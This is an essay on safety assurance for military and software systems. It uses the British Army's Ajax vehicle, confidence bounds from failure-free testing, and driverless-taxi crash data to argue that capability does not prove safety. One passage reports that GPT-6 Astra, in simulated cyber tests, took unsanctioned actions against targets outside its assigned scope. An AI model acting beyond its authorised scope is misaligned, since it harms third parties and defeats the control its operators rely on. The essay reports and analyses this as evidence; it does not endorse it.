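# Why capability does not prove safety, and what evidence an operational safety claim needs

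## What it means to call a system safe

Safety assurance means determining, and showing others, whether a machine will harm anyone more often or more severely than people have agreed to accept. Engineers do this for airliners, reactors and medical devices. Armed forces need it for aircraft, missiles and vehicles, which must be safe for their operators even though they are meant to be dangerous to an enemy. An official then decides whether to release the system for soldiers to train and fight with.

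People who build or want a system sometimes argue to that official that it is too advanced to fail, that it has never failed, or that its software is cleverer than its operators, so the only danger left is a crew that interferes. These are all claims about how well the system performs or has performed so far, but the official needs to know what harm it may do in the use he or she is about to permit.

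The example here is the British Army's Ajax, a tracked armoured vehicle that General Dynamics builds in South Wales. A company spokesman praised its performance, calling it the "world's most advanced, fully digitised, armoured fighting vehicle", and spoke about the safety of soldiers separately (Nation.Cymru, *Ajax armoured vehicle programme to ‘proceed cautiously’, says minister*, 2026). On 5 November 2025 Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness, declared that Ajax had reached initial operating capability, the point at which a force considers a new system ready for operations. Felstead (2026), in *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax*, reports that just over a week later the Army took the vehicles to Salisbury Plain for an exercise named Titan Storm, and halted it after eight days because 33 soldiers had reported symptoms of noise and vibration injury. Pollard later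 told the Commons that he had paused the declaration until the safety investigations ended, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Ajax initial operating capacity*.

### Capability, reliability and safety

*Capability* is what a system can do, measured by how well it performs its tasks. For Ajax, this includes how far away its sensors can pick out an enemy vehicle and how accurately its 40 mm cannon fires. *Reliability* is the probability that a system does what its specification requires for a stated time under stated conditions, such as a 90% chance that the vehicle completes a 24-hour patrol without a breakdown. *Safety* is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm for a stated use in a stated environment.

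The word "unacceptable" is important because it allows for some risk. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, defines risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency, and nobody can reduce that product to zero for a heavy vehicle full of fuel and ammunition. The risk that remains after the designers have added every safeguard and the Army has written every rule is the *residual risk*, and someone must accept it.

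A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm, whether or not any part has failed. If the hull of an Ajax shakes hard enough and long enough to injure the crew, that is a hazard even when every component matches its drawing. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) gives an example from cars. Engineers simulating a car's electronic design discovered that if a driver had the radio on and pressed the brake pedal while a rear window was moving, the air bags would deploy. The radio, the brake and the window could each be working, and the fault lay in how the circuits joined them.

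Hazards of this kind are easy to miss because people order a machine for its function and add safety or security as a further condition. Rushby observes that customers ask for a banking system that should be secure, never for a secure system that should do some banking. An army likewise asks for a reconnaissance vehicle and adds that it must not hurt its crew. The function shapes the design and supplies most of the obvious tests. The added condition is that something should *not* happen, and in Rushby's account it is more often violated through behaviour that nobody anticipated, either in a component or in another system next to it. For example, one part may overheat its neighbour.

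The last term, *operating conditions*, means the places, loads, users, durations and opponents the system will meet in service. For Ajax these include a cold plain in November, a crew with little experience of the vehicle, a long day's driving and, in war, an enemy whose actions affect when the vehicle can stop.

A reliable system can be unsafe. Suppose an Ajax starts every morning, finishes every patrol and never has a gun jam, but its hull vibrates enough at cruising speed to damage the hands and hearing of the soldiers inside. It does what its specification requires on every trip, and each trip adds to the crew's exposure. A less reliable version that spent half its life in the workshop would injure fewer people.

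An Ajax whose engine controller shuts the engine down whenever a sensor gives a doubtful reading might strand its crew twice a week on a training area and injure nobody. It would be unreliable but safe for that use. The National Research Council committee similarly says that a system can be dependable even though some of its functions fail repeatedly, and undependable without any obvious failure if it has unexpected effects on its surroundings. But if the Army sends the same Ajax down a road under artillery fire, the shutdown that protected the crew becomes a hazard. Reliability therefore does affect safety, sometimes heavily, but its effect depends on the use and the environment.

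The real Ajax had both kinds of trouble, which makes them easy to confuse. Jonathan Simcock, a project-delivery specialist whom the Ministry of Defence commissioned to review the programme, found design and build-quality defects that, in words Felstead quotes, made the vehicles "unreliable, impractical to train on, hard to operate, and difficult to maintain". Engineers could fix all of these problems and still have to show separately that the vehicle no longer made soldiers ill.

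### The five parts of a complete safety claim

Pollard asked whether Ajax was safe. According to Forces News' *Head of the Army told me Ajax was safe to operate*, the Chief of the General Staff and the National Armaments Director confirmed in writing that it was "demonstrably safe". After Titan Storm, Pollard ordered a review of the advice ministers had received. Civil Service World's *‘Angry is an understatement’* reports that the review found the submissions accurate in declaring Ajax safe to operate, but that they left out the full breadth of the known, aggregated safety risk, particularly on vibration injuries and the programme's earlier problems.

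The two findings are compatible because the sentence "Ajax is safe" commits the speaker to so little that it can be accurate without settling the matter for a minister. The National Research Council committee argues that no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so anyone who makes a claim has to state the property, the assumptions about the environment and the level of dependability, preferably as a number. For a military system, it helps to divide this into five parts: the harm, the use, the environment, the version and the tolerable rate of harm.

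**The harm.** Ajax might damage its gunner's hearing, run over a soldier standing behind it or kill a bystander with a misdirected round, and evidence about one of these is of very little use to an official judging the others. How the claim words the harm also matters. Pollard (2026) told Parliament that the Army's investigators had found a combination of factors behind the soldiers' symptoms rather than a single mechanism. The Nation.Cymru account of his statement lists technical issues, uneven training and experience, cold, and the air quality inside the vehicle. Had the Army claimed only that vibration would not injure the crew, it could now argue that the claim still stood because cold and bad air were partly to blame. It could not argue this if it had claimed that riding in the vehicle would not make soldiers ill.

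Whether a system is safe depends on its use. A vehicle may be safe to drive round a test track at walking pace but unsafe on a week-long exercise. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) defines a safety case in terms of a system that is safe "for a given application in a given environment", so British officials already have official wording for this part of a safety claim and the next.

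**The environment.** The Ministry told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that there were no safety concerns about Ajax provided that soldiers operated and maintained it correctly within its design parameters. This is a better argument than "it is safe" because it states conditions. However, Dartford reports in *MPs question if Army’s £6.3 billion Ajax armoured vehicle will ever be…* that crews had instructions to carry out maintenance checks every time they stopped, and that the Ministry did not explain how they could do this during long periods in combat. The committee's chairman, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, called the Ministry's argument "an insult to intelligence". His objection is sound because, although the Ministry's statement may well have been true, it covered conditions that the Army could not expect to meet in the war for which Pollard had declared the vehicle ready.

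Conditions of this sort also need managing after an official has accepted them. The Ministry's 2024 guidance tells project staff who proceed with limits on a system's use to ask how they will inform the people who need to know, how they will enforce the limits, whether the limits create new hazards and whether several limits might interact badly. A check at every halt, for example, may well create a new hazard if the crew must leave the protection of their armour to do it.

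A claim that a system is safe must specify which version it covers. Ajax, for example, has never been a single machine. According to the National Audit Office's *The Ajax programme* (2022), by December 2021 General Dynamics had assembled 143 of the 589 vehicles on order, at various standards of capability, and the Army had received 26 of them. In September 2021 the vehicles carried 27 limitations of use, 22 of them related to safety. An officer who called Ajax safe that year would have had to say which vehicles he meant and which limitations he was assuming.

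Software makes this worse because a developer can change it without changing anything a crew can see. Unchanged software can also fail when its environment changes. Ariane 4's guidance software was dependable in that rocket, but its makers reused it in Ariane 5, where the assumptions about its environment no longer held, and the new rocket failed catastrophically. The Ministry's guidance accordingly requires a contractor who relies on past experience with a system to show that the experience applies to the updated system.

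Since some risk always remains, a safety claim has to state how much is tolerable. Civil aviation has the clearest scheme, which Rushby sets out. Regulators rank failures by severity and set a maximum rate for each rank. A catastrophic failure, one that would prevent the aircraft from flying on and landing safely, should be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operating life of all aircraft of that type. As an aid to judgement, the American regulator offers a figure of about one in a billion per flight-hour. For the next two ranks, the figures are about one in ten million and one in a hundred thousand.

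Such numbers mean little until multiplied by hours of use. If the Army ran all 589 Ajax vehicles for 300 hours a year over 25 years, the fleet would accumulate about 4.4 million hours. A serious accident with a probability of one in a hundred thousand per hour would then happen about 44 times on average, while one with a probability of one in ten million per hour would probably never happen. An eight-day exercise might not reveal any difference between vehicles with these two accident rates.

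Under the British Ministry of Defence's guidance, projects should show that risks are tolerable and also "as low as reasonably practicable". A project that already meets the ceiling for tolerable risk must therefore keep reducing the risk until further reduction would take a disproportionate effort.

### From "it is safe" to a complete claim

If the Army had filled in all five parts, its claim for Ajax might have read as follows. The figures and version numbers are only illustrative. A crew-day is one soldier riding in the vehicle for one day.

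> Until 31 December 2027, trained crews may drive turreted Ajax vehicles of build standard 4, with software release 4.2, on training areas in Britain. They will drive for at most six hours a day, in temperatures between −5 °C and 30 °C, and will carry out the listed maintenance checks at every halt. Under these conditions, noise, vibration, cold and cabin air together will injure soldiers or make them ill no more than once in 10,000 crew-days.

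This claim is much less comfortable to sign than "demonstrably safe", but it is better because events can refute it. Even if a thousand soldiers had ridden in the vehicles for all eight days of Titan Storm, they would have accumulated only 8,000 crew-days, and the Army would have expected about one case under the claim. It received 33 reports of symptoms. The Army would then have known either that the claim was false or that crews had not kept to the stated conditions in an ordinary exercise.

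The claim also clearly gives no support to sending Ajax to war. An official who read it would see that it could justify releasing Ajax for training, but that declaring Ajax ready for operations needed a further claim, with its own evidence about combat. The statement "Ajax is safe to operate" did not distinguish between training and combat.

A list of conditions like this can give the developer an excuse for any accident that happens outside them, such as at −6 °C or in the seventh hour. The remedy is to treat the users as part of the system. The National Research Council committee holds that if a system meets its criteria only when people act in certain ways, the evidence must include an estimate of how likely they are to act that way. For the Ajax claim, this means watching real crews at real halts and counting how many do the checks.

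### The developer, the assessor and the sign-off authority

Three parties have to deal with a safety claim. The *developer* builds the system, knows most about it and produces most of the evidence, but it also has money at stake. For example, the Ministry of Defence's *Ajax Noise and Vibration Review* (2021) recorded continuing disputes between the Ministry and the developer, General Dynamics, over noise and vibration, on which the Army needed frank evidence.

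The *independent assessor* looks for flaws in the developer's claim and evidence, and must have no stake in the release. Civil aviation builds this independence into its rules. Rushby explains that the main guidelines for aircraft software set 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and that 33 of them require checkers who are independent of the people who wrote the software. At the next level down, 21 of 69 objectives require independent checkers.

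The *sign-off authority* is the named official who accepts the residual risk and releases the system for use. Pollard made the declaration for Ajax. Felstead recounts that the day before, Pollard took the unusual step of seeking reassurance from five people: the National Armaments Director, the head of the Army and his deputy, the general in charge of the Field Army, and the official responsible for the programme. All five worked for the organisations that were buying the vehicle or preparing to use it. According to Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026), Simcock found no evidence that leaders had knowingly concealed safety concerns, and pointed to optimism bias, poor communication and failures of listening. LBC's *Troubled Ajax Army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds* quotes his finding that "concerns raised by staff were often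 disregarded". Asking more senior people inside the programme could not fix this, however honestly they answered, because the concerns had been lost before they reached them.

The developer should hand over an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. The assessor should try to find flaws in it, and the authority should read it before signing.

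## Why capability does not prove safety

People who conclude that a system is safe because it is so good at its job are making an argument, and it is easier to judge when written out:

1. This system performs its tasks very well.
2. A system that performs its tasks very well does not cause unacceptable harm.
3. Therefore this system will not cause unacceptable harm in the use we are asking you to approve.

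The argument that a capable system is safe needs two premises, that the system performs well and that good performance rules out unacceptable harm. The conclusion follows from these premises. Developers usually have plenty of evidence for the first, such as trial results and demonstrations, but they seldom mention the second. People who believe the second premise may think that systems only do harm when they do their job badly, that the makers of a sophisticated system have removed its faults, or that an intelligent system will catch its own mistakes. These beliefs are wrong for different reasons.

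### "It performs well, so it will not cause harm"

The National Research Council committee gives an example from intensive care, where doctors may connect a patient to a dozen or more devices that different teams designed in isolation. Each device is designed to keep one thing steady, such as heart rate, breathing or blood chemistry, without accounting for the others, although the patient's body links them all. Together, the devices can stabilise the patient badly and do harm, even if each controls its own quantity well. The committee concludes that a system can be faulty even when its components are correct. It adds that systems often fail in circumstances that their specifications left out or got wrong, and that these failures are far more common, and often far more serious, than those caused by simple coding errors.

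The same thing can happen with a weapon. Suppose an army specifies that an air-defence battery should engage any fast object that descends towards it without answering a radio identification signal. A damaged friendly jet returns in a steep descent with a dead radio. The battery detects it at long range, tracks it accurately and shoots it down. Every part has worked as designed, and a better radar or a faster missile would only have made the pilot's death more certain.

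Performance scores can also hide harm because they usually count all errors alike. Imagine two image recognisers, each tested on 1,000 pictures of vehicles. The first gets 99% right, and its ten errors are all ambulances labelled as armoured vehicles. The second gets 95% right, and its fifty errors are all armoured vehicles it fails to spot. The first has the better score but is more likely to get an ambulance crew killed, while the second might get soldiers killed by missing a tank. An official would have to decide which harm matters in the intended use, and the scores do not help with that decision.

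Capability also increases the harm that a single wrong action can do. Since risk is severity multiplied by frequency, an improvement that makes errors rarer can still raise the risk if it makes each error worse. If a new munition goes astray half as often as the old one but kills ten times as many people when it does, the expected number of deaths rises fivefold. Increasing a munition's range from 5 km to 200 km also makes the area where it could come down 1,600 times as large.

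Users add to the danger by relying on whatever works well. The National Research Council committee gives the example of a moving map in a cockpit, which designers generally do not treat as critical to flight but which a pilot may come to depend on. Pilots would rely less on a map that often froze, so its failures would do less damage.

Some AI developers already treat capability as a reason for more caution. In 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capability. It responded by listing additional safeguards against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. This response is at least consistent with the opposite argument, that a model is safe because it is too weak to do serious harm, though that argument has its own weaknesses.

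### "It is sophisticated, so its faults have been removed"

This point holds for worn or badly made parts, which good engineers do get rid of, but software fails for different reasons. *Evaluation of Software Dependability* (Littlewood, 1996) explains the difference. Hardware used to fail mainly because components broke at random, and engineers developed theories that let them build very reliable machines out of imperfect components. Software has no physical parts to break. It fails because somebody misunderstood the problem or made a mistake in solving it, and every copy contains the same mistake.

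Designers also have little control over how dependable their software will be. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a mechanical engineer can, to some degree, choose how reliable a part will be by adjusting its design and manufacture, but a programmer cannot. Programmers often have no successful earlier design to learn from. Digital systems can also respond very differently to nearly identical inputs. A steel beam that holds eleven tonnes will hold ten, but a program that works on the inputs 9 and 11 may fail on 10. Software fails when particular events coincide, often in combinations that are not obvious, and testers cannot find these combinations simply by increasing the load until the software fails.

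Added functions make design faults more likely and harder to find. Littlewood and Strigini observe that engineers may turn to software to avoid the unreliability of hardware, then often use its versatility to build a more complex product that does more. They consider this understandable in routine, low-risk uses but questionable where safety is at stake. They mention the thermostat as a simple case. A mechanical thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as it warms, and an engineer can understand everything it will do. A software thermostat needs a processor, a sensor and a program, and its maker can then cheaply add a timer, a holiday mode and a phone app. Ten functions that can each be on or off make 1,024 combinations, and twenty make more than a million. Testing each function separately would cover only a tiny fraction of these.

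Another drawback of new functions is that nobody has experience of how they fail. Littlewood suggests that the greatest break with earlier designs in fifty years of civil aviation came when manufacturers put computers in charge of engines and flight controls. Software also lets engineers build aerodynamically unstable aircraft, which they could hardly have contemplated with conventional hardware. He warns that knowing software can in principle deliver a new function is very different from knowing it will do so dependably.

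The propulsion system of the US Navy cruiser *Yorktown*, which one newspaper called a "smart ship", failed on 21 September 1997 because of a software failure, according to the National Research Council. An engineer at a fleet support centre blamed the way the Navy had integrated an off-the-shelf operating system without keeping its processes separate enough. A ship with simpler engine controls would have had less automation, but a fault of that kind could not have stopped it.

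The committee says that even an organisation with the very best process can produce seriously flawed software, so a maker cannot prove its system safe by pointing to excellent engineers who fix every fault they find. Repairs carry a risk too, because each one changes the design. Littlewood notes that programmers commonly introduce new faults while trying to remove old ones.

The link between complexity and faults is imprecise. Littlewood admits that nobody has a satisfactory measure of complexity, and that the few proposed measures mostly measure size and have no established relationship with dependability. He also says that software had caused surprisingly few catastrophic failures up to 1996. An official therefore cannot conclude that twice as much code means twice as many faults. But the maker's argument depends on sophistication being a sign that the faults are gone, and there is no reason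 to think it is.

A sophisticated system can still be safe. Littlewood suggests confining the functions on which safety depends to a small, tightly controlled core and letting the rest be as elaborate as the customer likes. The system's safety would then rest on the simplicity of its core, so the maker would need to provide evidence about the core.

Littlewood and Strigini remark that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones because protection from the enemy depends largely on advanced technology, while protection from the system's own faults calls for simple, conservative designs. For example, a new defensive system might halve the chance of losing an aircraft to enemy fire, from one in 500 combat sorties to one in 1,000, but destroy one aircraft in every 20,000 sorties of any kind through its own faults. In 20,000 combat sorties, it would save twenty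 aircraft and destroy one. In 20,000 training flights, it would save none and still destroy one. The air force would lose fewer aircraft overall only if more than one sortie in twenty were flown in combat. An official could reasonably accept the system for a war and refuse it for peacetime training, but in both cases the official would be assuming that the faults exist and weighing them against the protection.

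### "It is intelligent, so it will notice and avoid its own errors"

A system can correct only errors that show up in something it checks. Suppose a drone takes its position from three satellite receivers and ignores any receiver that disagrees with the other two. This would catch a broken receiver. But if an enemy broadcasts false satellite signals, all three receivers will give the same wrong position, and the drone will accept it and fly to the wrong place. Better processing of the three readings would not help much. The drone would need a different source of information, such as a compass and a record of its own speed, and its designers would have had to anticipate the attack.

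Self-correction is even less useful when the mistake is in the instructions. The air-defence battery that shot down the friendly jet had no error to detect, because it correctly followed a specification that the army had written incorrectly.

Attempts at self-correction can also do harm. The National Research Council committee explains that when a component detects a problem and carries on in a reduced mode, it may thwart the response of another component that was better placed to deal with the error. The second component's attempts to work around this may then cause further trouble elsewhere. It might have been better for the first component to shut down, though a designer who looks at that component in isolation may think the reduced mode wise.

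A system's skill at a task also does not show which actions it will treat as permitted. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that, in simulated cyber tests, GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions against targets outside its assigned scope more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Next Web, the rates were 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, and the Astra tested was a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which screen for dangerous use, switched off.

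OpenAI reports the opposite from its own evaluations, in which Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both results could be correct, since the two organisations ran different tests. AISI's comparison does not prove that greater capability caused the higher rate, because the models' training also differed. It does show that an official cannot assume the more capable of two models will be the one that keeps to its orders. OpenAI does not assume this either, as it attributes Astra's improved conduct to changes in the training data and in how it graded the model during training.

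### What the maker's word is worth

The maker knows the system better than anyone, so even if "it is too capable to fail" is a weak argument, an official might reasonably treat it as testimony and ask how much weight to give it. By Bayes' rule, the statement is evidence of safety to the extent that makers are more likely to say this when a system is safe than when it is unsafe.

Suppose an official thinks a system is as likely to be safe as unsafe. Suppose also that its maker says "too capable to fail" about 95% of its safe systems and 80% of its unsafe ones. These figures are invented, but a company with something to sell might well behave in this way. Out of 200 such systems, 100 would be safe and 100 unsafe, and the maker would praise 95 of the safe ones and 80 of the unsafe ones. Of the 175 systems that it praised, 95 would be safe, which is about 54%:

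> P(safe, given the claim) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5) = 0.475 / 0.875 ≈ 0.54

The official started at 50%, so the maker's assurance barely changed his estimate. He would have learned more if the maker had declined to give it. The maker would decline for only 25 of the 200 systems, 20 of them unsafe, so the probability that the system was safe would fall to 20%. A test that safe systems pass 95% of the time and unsafe ones 10% of the time would also be far more informative than the assurance, since a pass would raise the probability from 50% to about 90%.

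The same assurance from several people is no stronger evidence than from one if they all got it from the same source, as the five people Pollard asked about Ajax may have. With the invented figures above, an official who treated five such assurances as independent would multiply the odds by the same factor five times and arrive at 70%. If all five people were repeating one briefing, the right answer would still be 54%.

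An official can estimate the real figures by checking what the maker said about its earlier systems that later hurt people. A company that has often warned customers about its bad products deserves more trust when it praises another.

The assurance loses even its small value if the people who give it blame every failure on misuse. If an automatic gun with a crew who can override it fires at the wrong target, the maker can blame the crew for interfering if they touched the controls, or for failing to supervise if they did not. No accident could then count against the gun, so the claim that it is safe is as consistent with ten accidents in a year as with none. An official therefore cannot use the claim to estimate how many accidents to expect, and a year without accidents does not support it. People can protect a belief in this way without intending to deceive, as they did with the assumption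 that the Royal Air Force's old Nimrod patrol aircraft was "safe anyway".

Crews do misuse equipment, and some accidents are their fault. A maker can use this defence honestly if it writes down, before the system enters service, what counts as misuse and how often it expects crews to do it. An accident in which the crew followed the rules would then count against the system. If crews broke the rules ten times as often as predicted, that would also count against the maker's claim, because it would have designed the system on a wrong assumption about how crews behave.

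### When more capability does reduce harm

The best reply to all this is that capability sometimes does improve safety, because a lot of harm comes from lack of skill. Drivers hit things because they look away, react late or misjudge a gap, and a machine that did none of this would hurt fewer people. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that because surgeons make mistakes, even a moderately dependable surgical robot would often lower the risk to the patient.

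Driverless taxis are the best-documented example. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent peer-reviewed comparison between human drivers and the cars of Waymo, an American company that runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's own researchers wrote it. They compared the crash rate over 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with the rate for human drivers in the same areas, which they calculated from police records and state estimates of distance travelled. They left out motorways, which Waymo's taxis were not using, and weighted the human rate towards the parts of each city where the taxis drove most. They also raised the human rate for injury crashes, because people fail to report many crashes to the police. Of the eleven crash types they compared, collisions between vehicles at junctions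 showed the largest reduction. The taxis also had a significantly lower rate of injury crashes involving only one vehicle.

Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The figures come from the company and are not peer-reviewed. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. The breakdown by crash type supports the idea that the reduction comes from skill. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, and Waymo's cars had 15. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, from 169 to 88. Skilled driving can keep a car from hitting others, but it gives the car less control over whether others hit it.

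In an outside check, the benefit was smaller but still large. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, read operators' descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Their study, *Rise of the machines* (2026), is a preprint submitted to a journal. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. At the human rate there would have been about 200. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where data were limited, the rate was 4% higher than for humans. Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often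 than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

These comparisons have limits. During the IIHS study, Waymo did not use interstates and freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Driverless taxis also often travel empty, so there are fewer people on board to hurt. Using federal reports from several operators, Jang (2026) found in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that somebody was hurt in 28% of the more serious crashes involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, their figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap. Empty cars do not explain why Waymo has fewer crashes, but an official assessing passenger safety would have to allow for them.

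The comparisons of Waymo with human drivers counted crashes and injuries per mile, while Jang compared how often crashes injured someone. All of these researchers relied on measured harm rather than the quality of the cars' sensors or software, so their methods could also have shown that the cars were dangerous. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. Like Waymo's system, it is classed as Level 4, meaning it is designed to do all the driving without supervision under certain conditions. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. That rate comes from tests and Waymo's from public roads, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, a buyer who knew only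 that both systems could drive themselves could not have told which was safer than a person.

Waymo says it uses a safety case, not its crash statistics, to decide whether a new version of its software is safe enough to release, and then uses the statistics to check that decision afterwards. An army about to field a new vehicle must also decide without such statistics, because its soldiers have not yet driven enough miles to show how often the vehicle injures them.

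## What a record of success can prove

Suppose the Army drives a new vehicle for 1,000 hours and it injures nobody. Engineers call a run of tests or hours with no observed failure *failure-free testing*. The record is evidence against a high injury rate, because a vehicle that injured someone every 100 hours on average would almost never get through 1,000 hours without an injury. But a vehicle that injured someone every 2,000 hours on average would do so about 61% of the time, so the record does little to rule out that rate. Statisticians use a *confidence bound* to give the highest failure rate that the data have not ruled out at a given level of confidence.

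### The 3/n rule

Consider a system that works on demand, such as an ejection seat. Assume that every trial has the same probability of failure, p, whatever happened in earlier trials. One trial succeeds with probability 1 − p, so n trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

> (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

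If the failure rate p were above the 95% upper bound, a run of n independent trials without a failure would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. After 100 clean trials the bound is 0.0295, or about 3 failures in 100. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n unless n is very small. For ten trials, the exact bound is 0.26 and the approximation gives 0.30.

The same reasoning works for a system that runs continuously, such as an engine controller. If it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, it survives t hours with probability e^(−λt). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on λ of about 3/t. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the Army can therefore claim only that the system fails less than about 3 times per 1,000 hours, or once every 333 hours. To claim less than about one failure per 10,000 hours, it would need about 30,000 hours without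 a failure. That would take one vehicle almost three and a half years of running day and night, or thirty vehicles 1,000 hours each.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, tabulate these requirements for the levels in an international standard on safety-related electronics. A claim of one failure in 100 million hours needs 300 million failure-free hours at 95% confidence and 460 million at 99%. Roltsch (2025) explains in *Information Technology (IT) System Reliability and Availability Testing* that testers often settle for 80% confidence to limit the cost of testing, accepting a 20% chance of passing a system that misses its minimum requirement. At 80% confidence, the claim of one failure in 10,000 hours needs only about 16,000 failure-free hours. An official who is given a bound on the failure rate without its confidence level cannot tell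 how much testing supports it.

A single failure raises the 95% bound from about 3/t to about 4.7/t, so the Army would need about 47,000 hours instead of 30,000 to support the same claim. Testers can easily make the bound look better than it is if they stop counting when the vehicle performs badly or reclassify the failure as a crew error.

The illustrative claim for Ajax, that no more than one soldier would suffer injury or illness in 10,000 crew-days, would need about 30,000 crew-days without an injury or illness. The Army could collect them by having 1,000 soldiers ride for 30 days each. Even that record would be weaker evidence than 30,000 independent tests, because soldiers who ride in the same vehicle on the same day are exposed to the same cold, air and vibration.

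### The odds of the next thousand hours

An official who is about to release a vehicle wants to know what it will do next, and a bound on its failure rate answers this only indirectly. Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an observer's beliefs, updates them with the test results and ends with a probability for the next stretch of hours. Their simplest observer has no prior belief about the system and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After t0 clean hours, this observer gives each rate λ a weight in proportion to e^(−λt0), the chance that a system with that rate would have lasted so long. At the same rate, the system would survive a further t hours with probability e^(−λt). Averaging over all the possible rates gives a very simple result:

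> P(no failure in the next t hours) = t0 / (t0 + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without one. It has a 91% chance of running for another 100 hours and a 9% chance of running for another 10,000. If the Army plans to run its new fleet for 10,000 hours in the first year, an observer who knows only that the system ran for 1,000 hours in testing without a failure has good reason to expect one that year.

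This observer would also be 95% sure that the failure rate was below 3/t0, so the Bayesian calculation and the confidence bound agree here. The more serious objection is that nobody is completely ignorant about a system they are testing, and Littlewood and Strigini admit that their ignorant observer is rather unrealistic. They therefore work out how much prior belief a demanding conclusion would require. Suppose the requirement is even odds of running for a million hours without failure, and the system has passed a 1,000-hour test. In one of their solutions, the observer must have put the chance of running for a million hours at about 46% before the test, which raised it to 50%. Nearly all of the observer's final confidence was there before the test, and an official would need to ask what it was based on.

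### What failures and past projects add

Most testing turns up failures, and programmers then fix the faults that caused them. These fixes don't necessarily mean that a system can reach whatever reliability is needed. Littlewood and Strigini used a statistical model and the test records of a command-and-control system to estimate how long it would run on average before its next failure. They compared this estimate with the total time the testers had run the system so far. All the times below are in the same units.

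| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Total time divided by mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th and 130th failures, the testers multiplied the running time by almost twelve, but the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. These figures come from one system and one model, though Littlewood and Strigini say they have consistently seen the same pattern in their work. It occurs because some faults cause failures more often than others. Testers tend to find the frequent ones first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it removes less of the remaining risk. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A tester would probably never find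 any particular one of these, but if customers ran 10,000 copies, each such fault would cause about two errors a year across all the copies.

Models of this kind usually assume that every fix works, but some fixes do not. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to become confident in a fix except to run the repaired software for a long time without failure, so the failure-free hours since the last change matter most.

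Developers also point to their methods, saying that everything they have built this way has worked. Littlewood and Strigini treat each project as an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success, where success means that the product really meets its reliability requirement. For an observer who starts with no opinion of the method, after n successes in n projects:

> expected chance of success next time = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

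A company that has succeeded on five out of five projects has a 6/7 chance, or about 86%, of succeeding on the next. After twenty out of twenty, the chance is 95%. It would need 998 successes in a row to reach 99.9%. Littlewood and Strigini think even these figures are probably optimistic, because a new project is seldom as similar to the old ones as the calculation assumes. Companies also rarely know whether their earlier products met their reliability requirements. If the requirement is one failure in ten million hours, 100,000 hours without a failure is not enough to show that a product meets it.

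### Why nobody can test to one failure in a billion hours

The American regulator's guideline for catastrophic airliner failures is about one per billion flight-hours. By the 3/n rule, testers would need three billion flight-hours without such a failure to support that figure. This would take one aircraft about 342,000 years of continuous flight, or a thousand aircraft about 342 years.

Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They assumed a slightly stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of ten billion hours between failures. The expected wait to see one failure is 1,141,550 years when testing a single copy of the system, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. Fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers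 can rarely afford more than ten.

Butler and Finelli also checked whether debugging offers a shortcut. In an earlier experiment, researchers had removed six faults from a program one at a time, and its chance of failing on each input fell from 0.98 to about 0.0008. Extending this trend, they found that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required rate, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, the estimated time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even assuming the trend continued perfectly.

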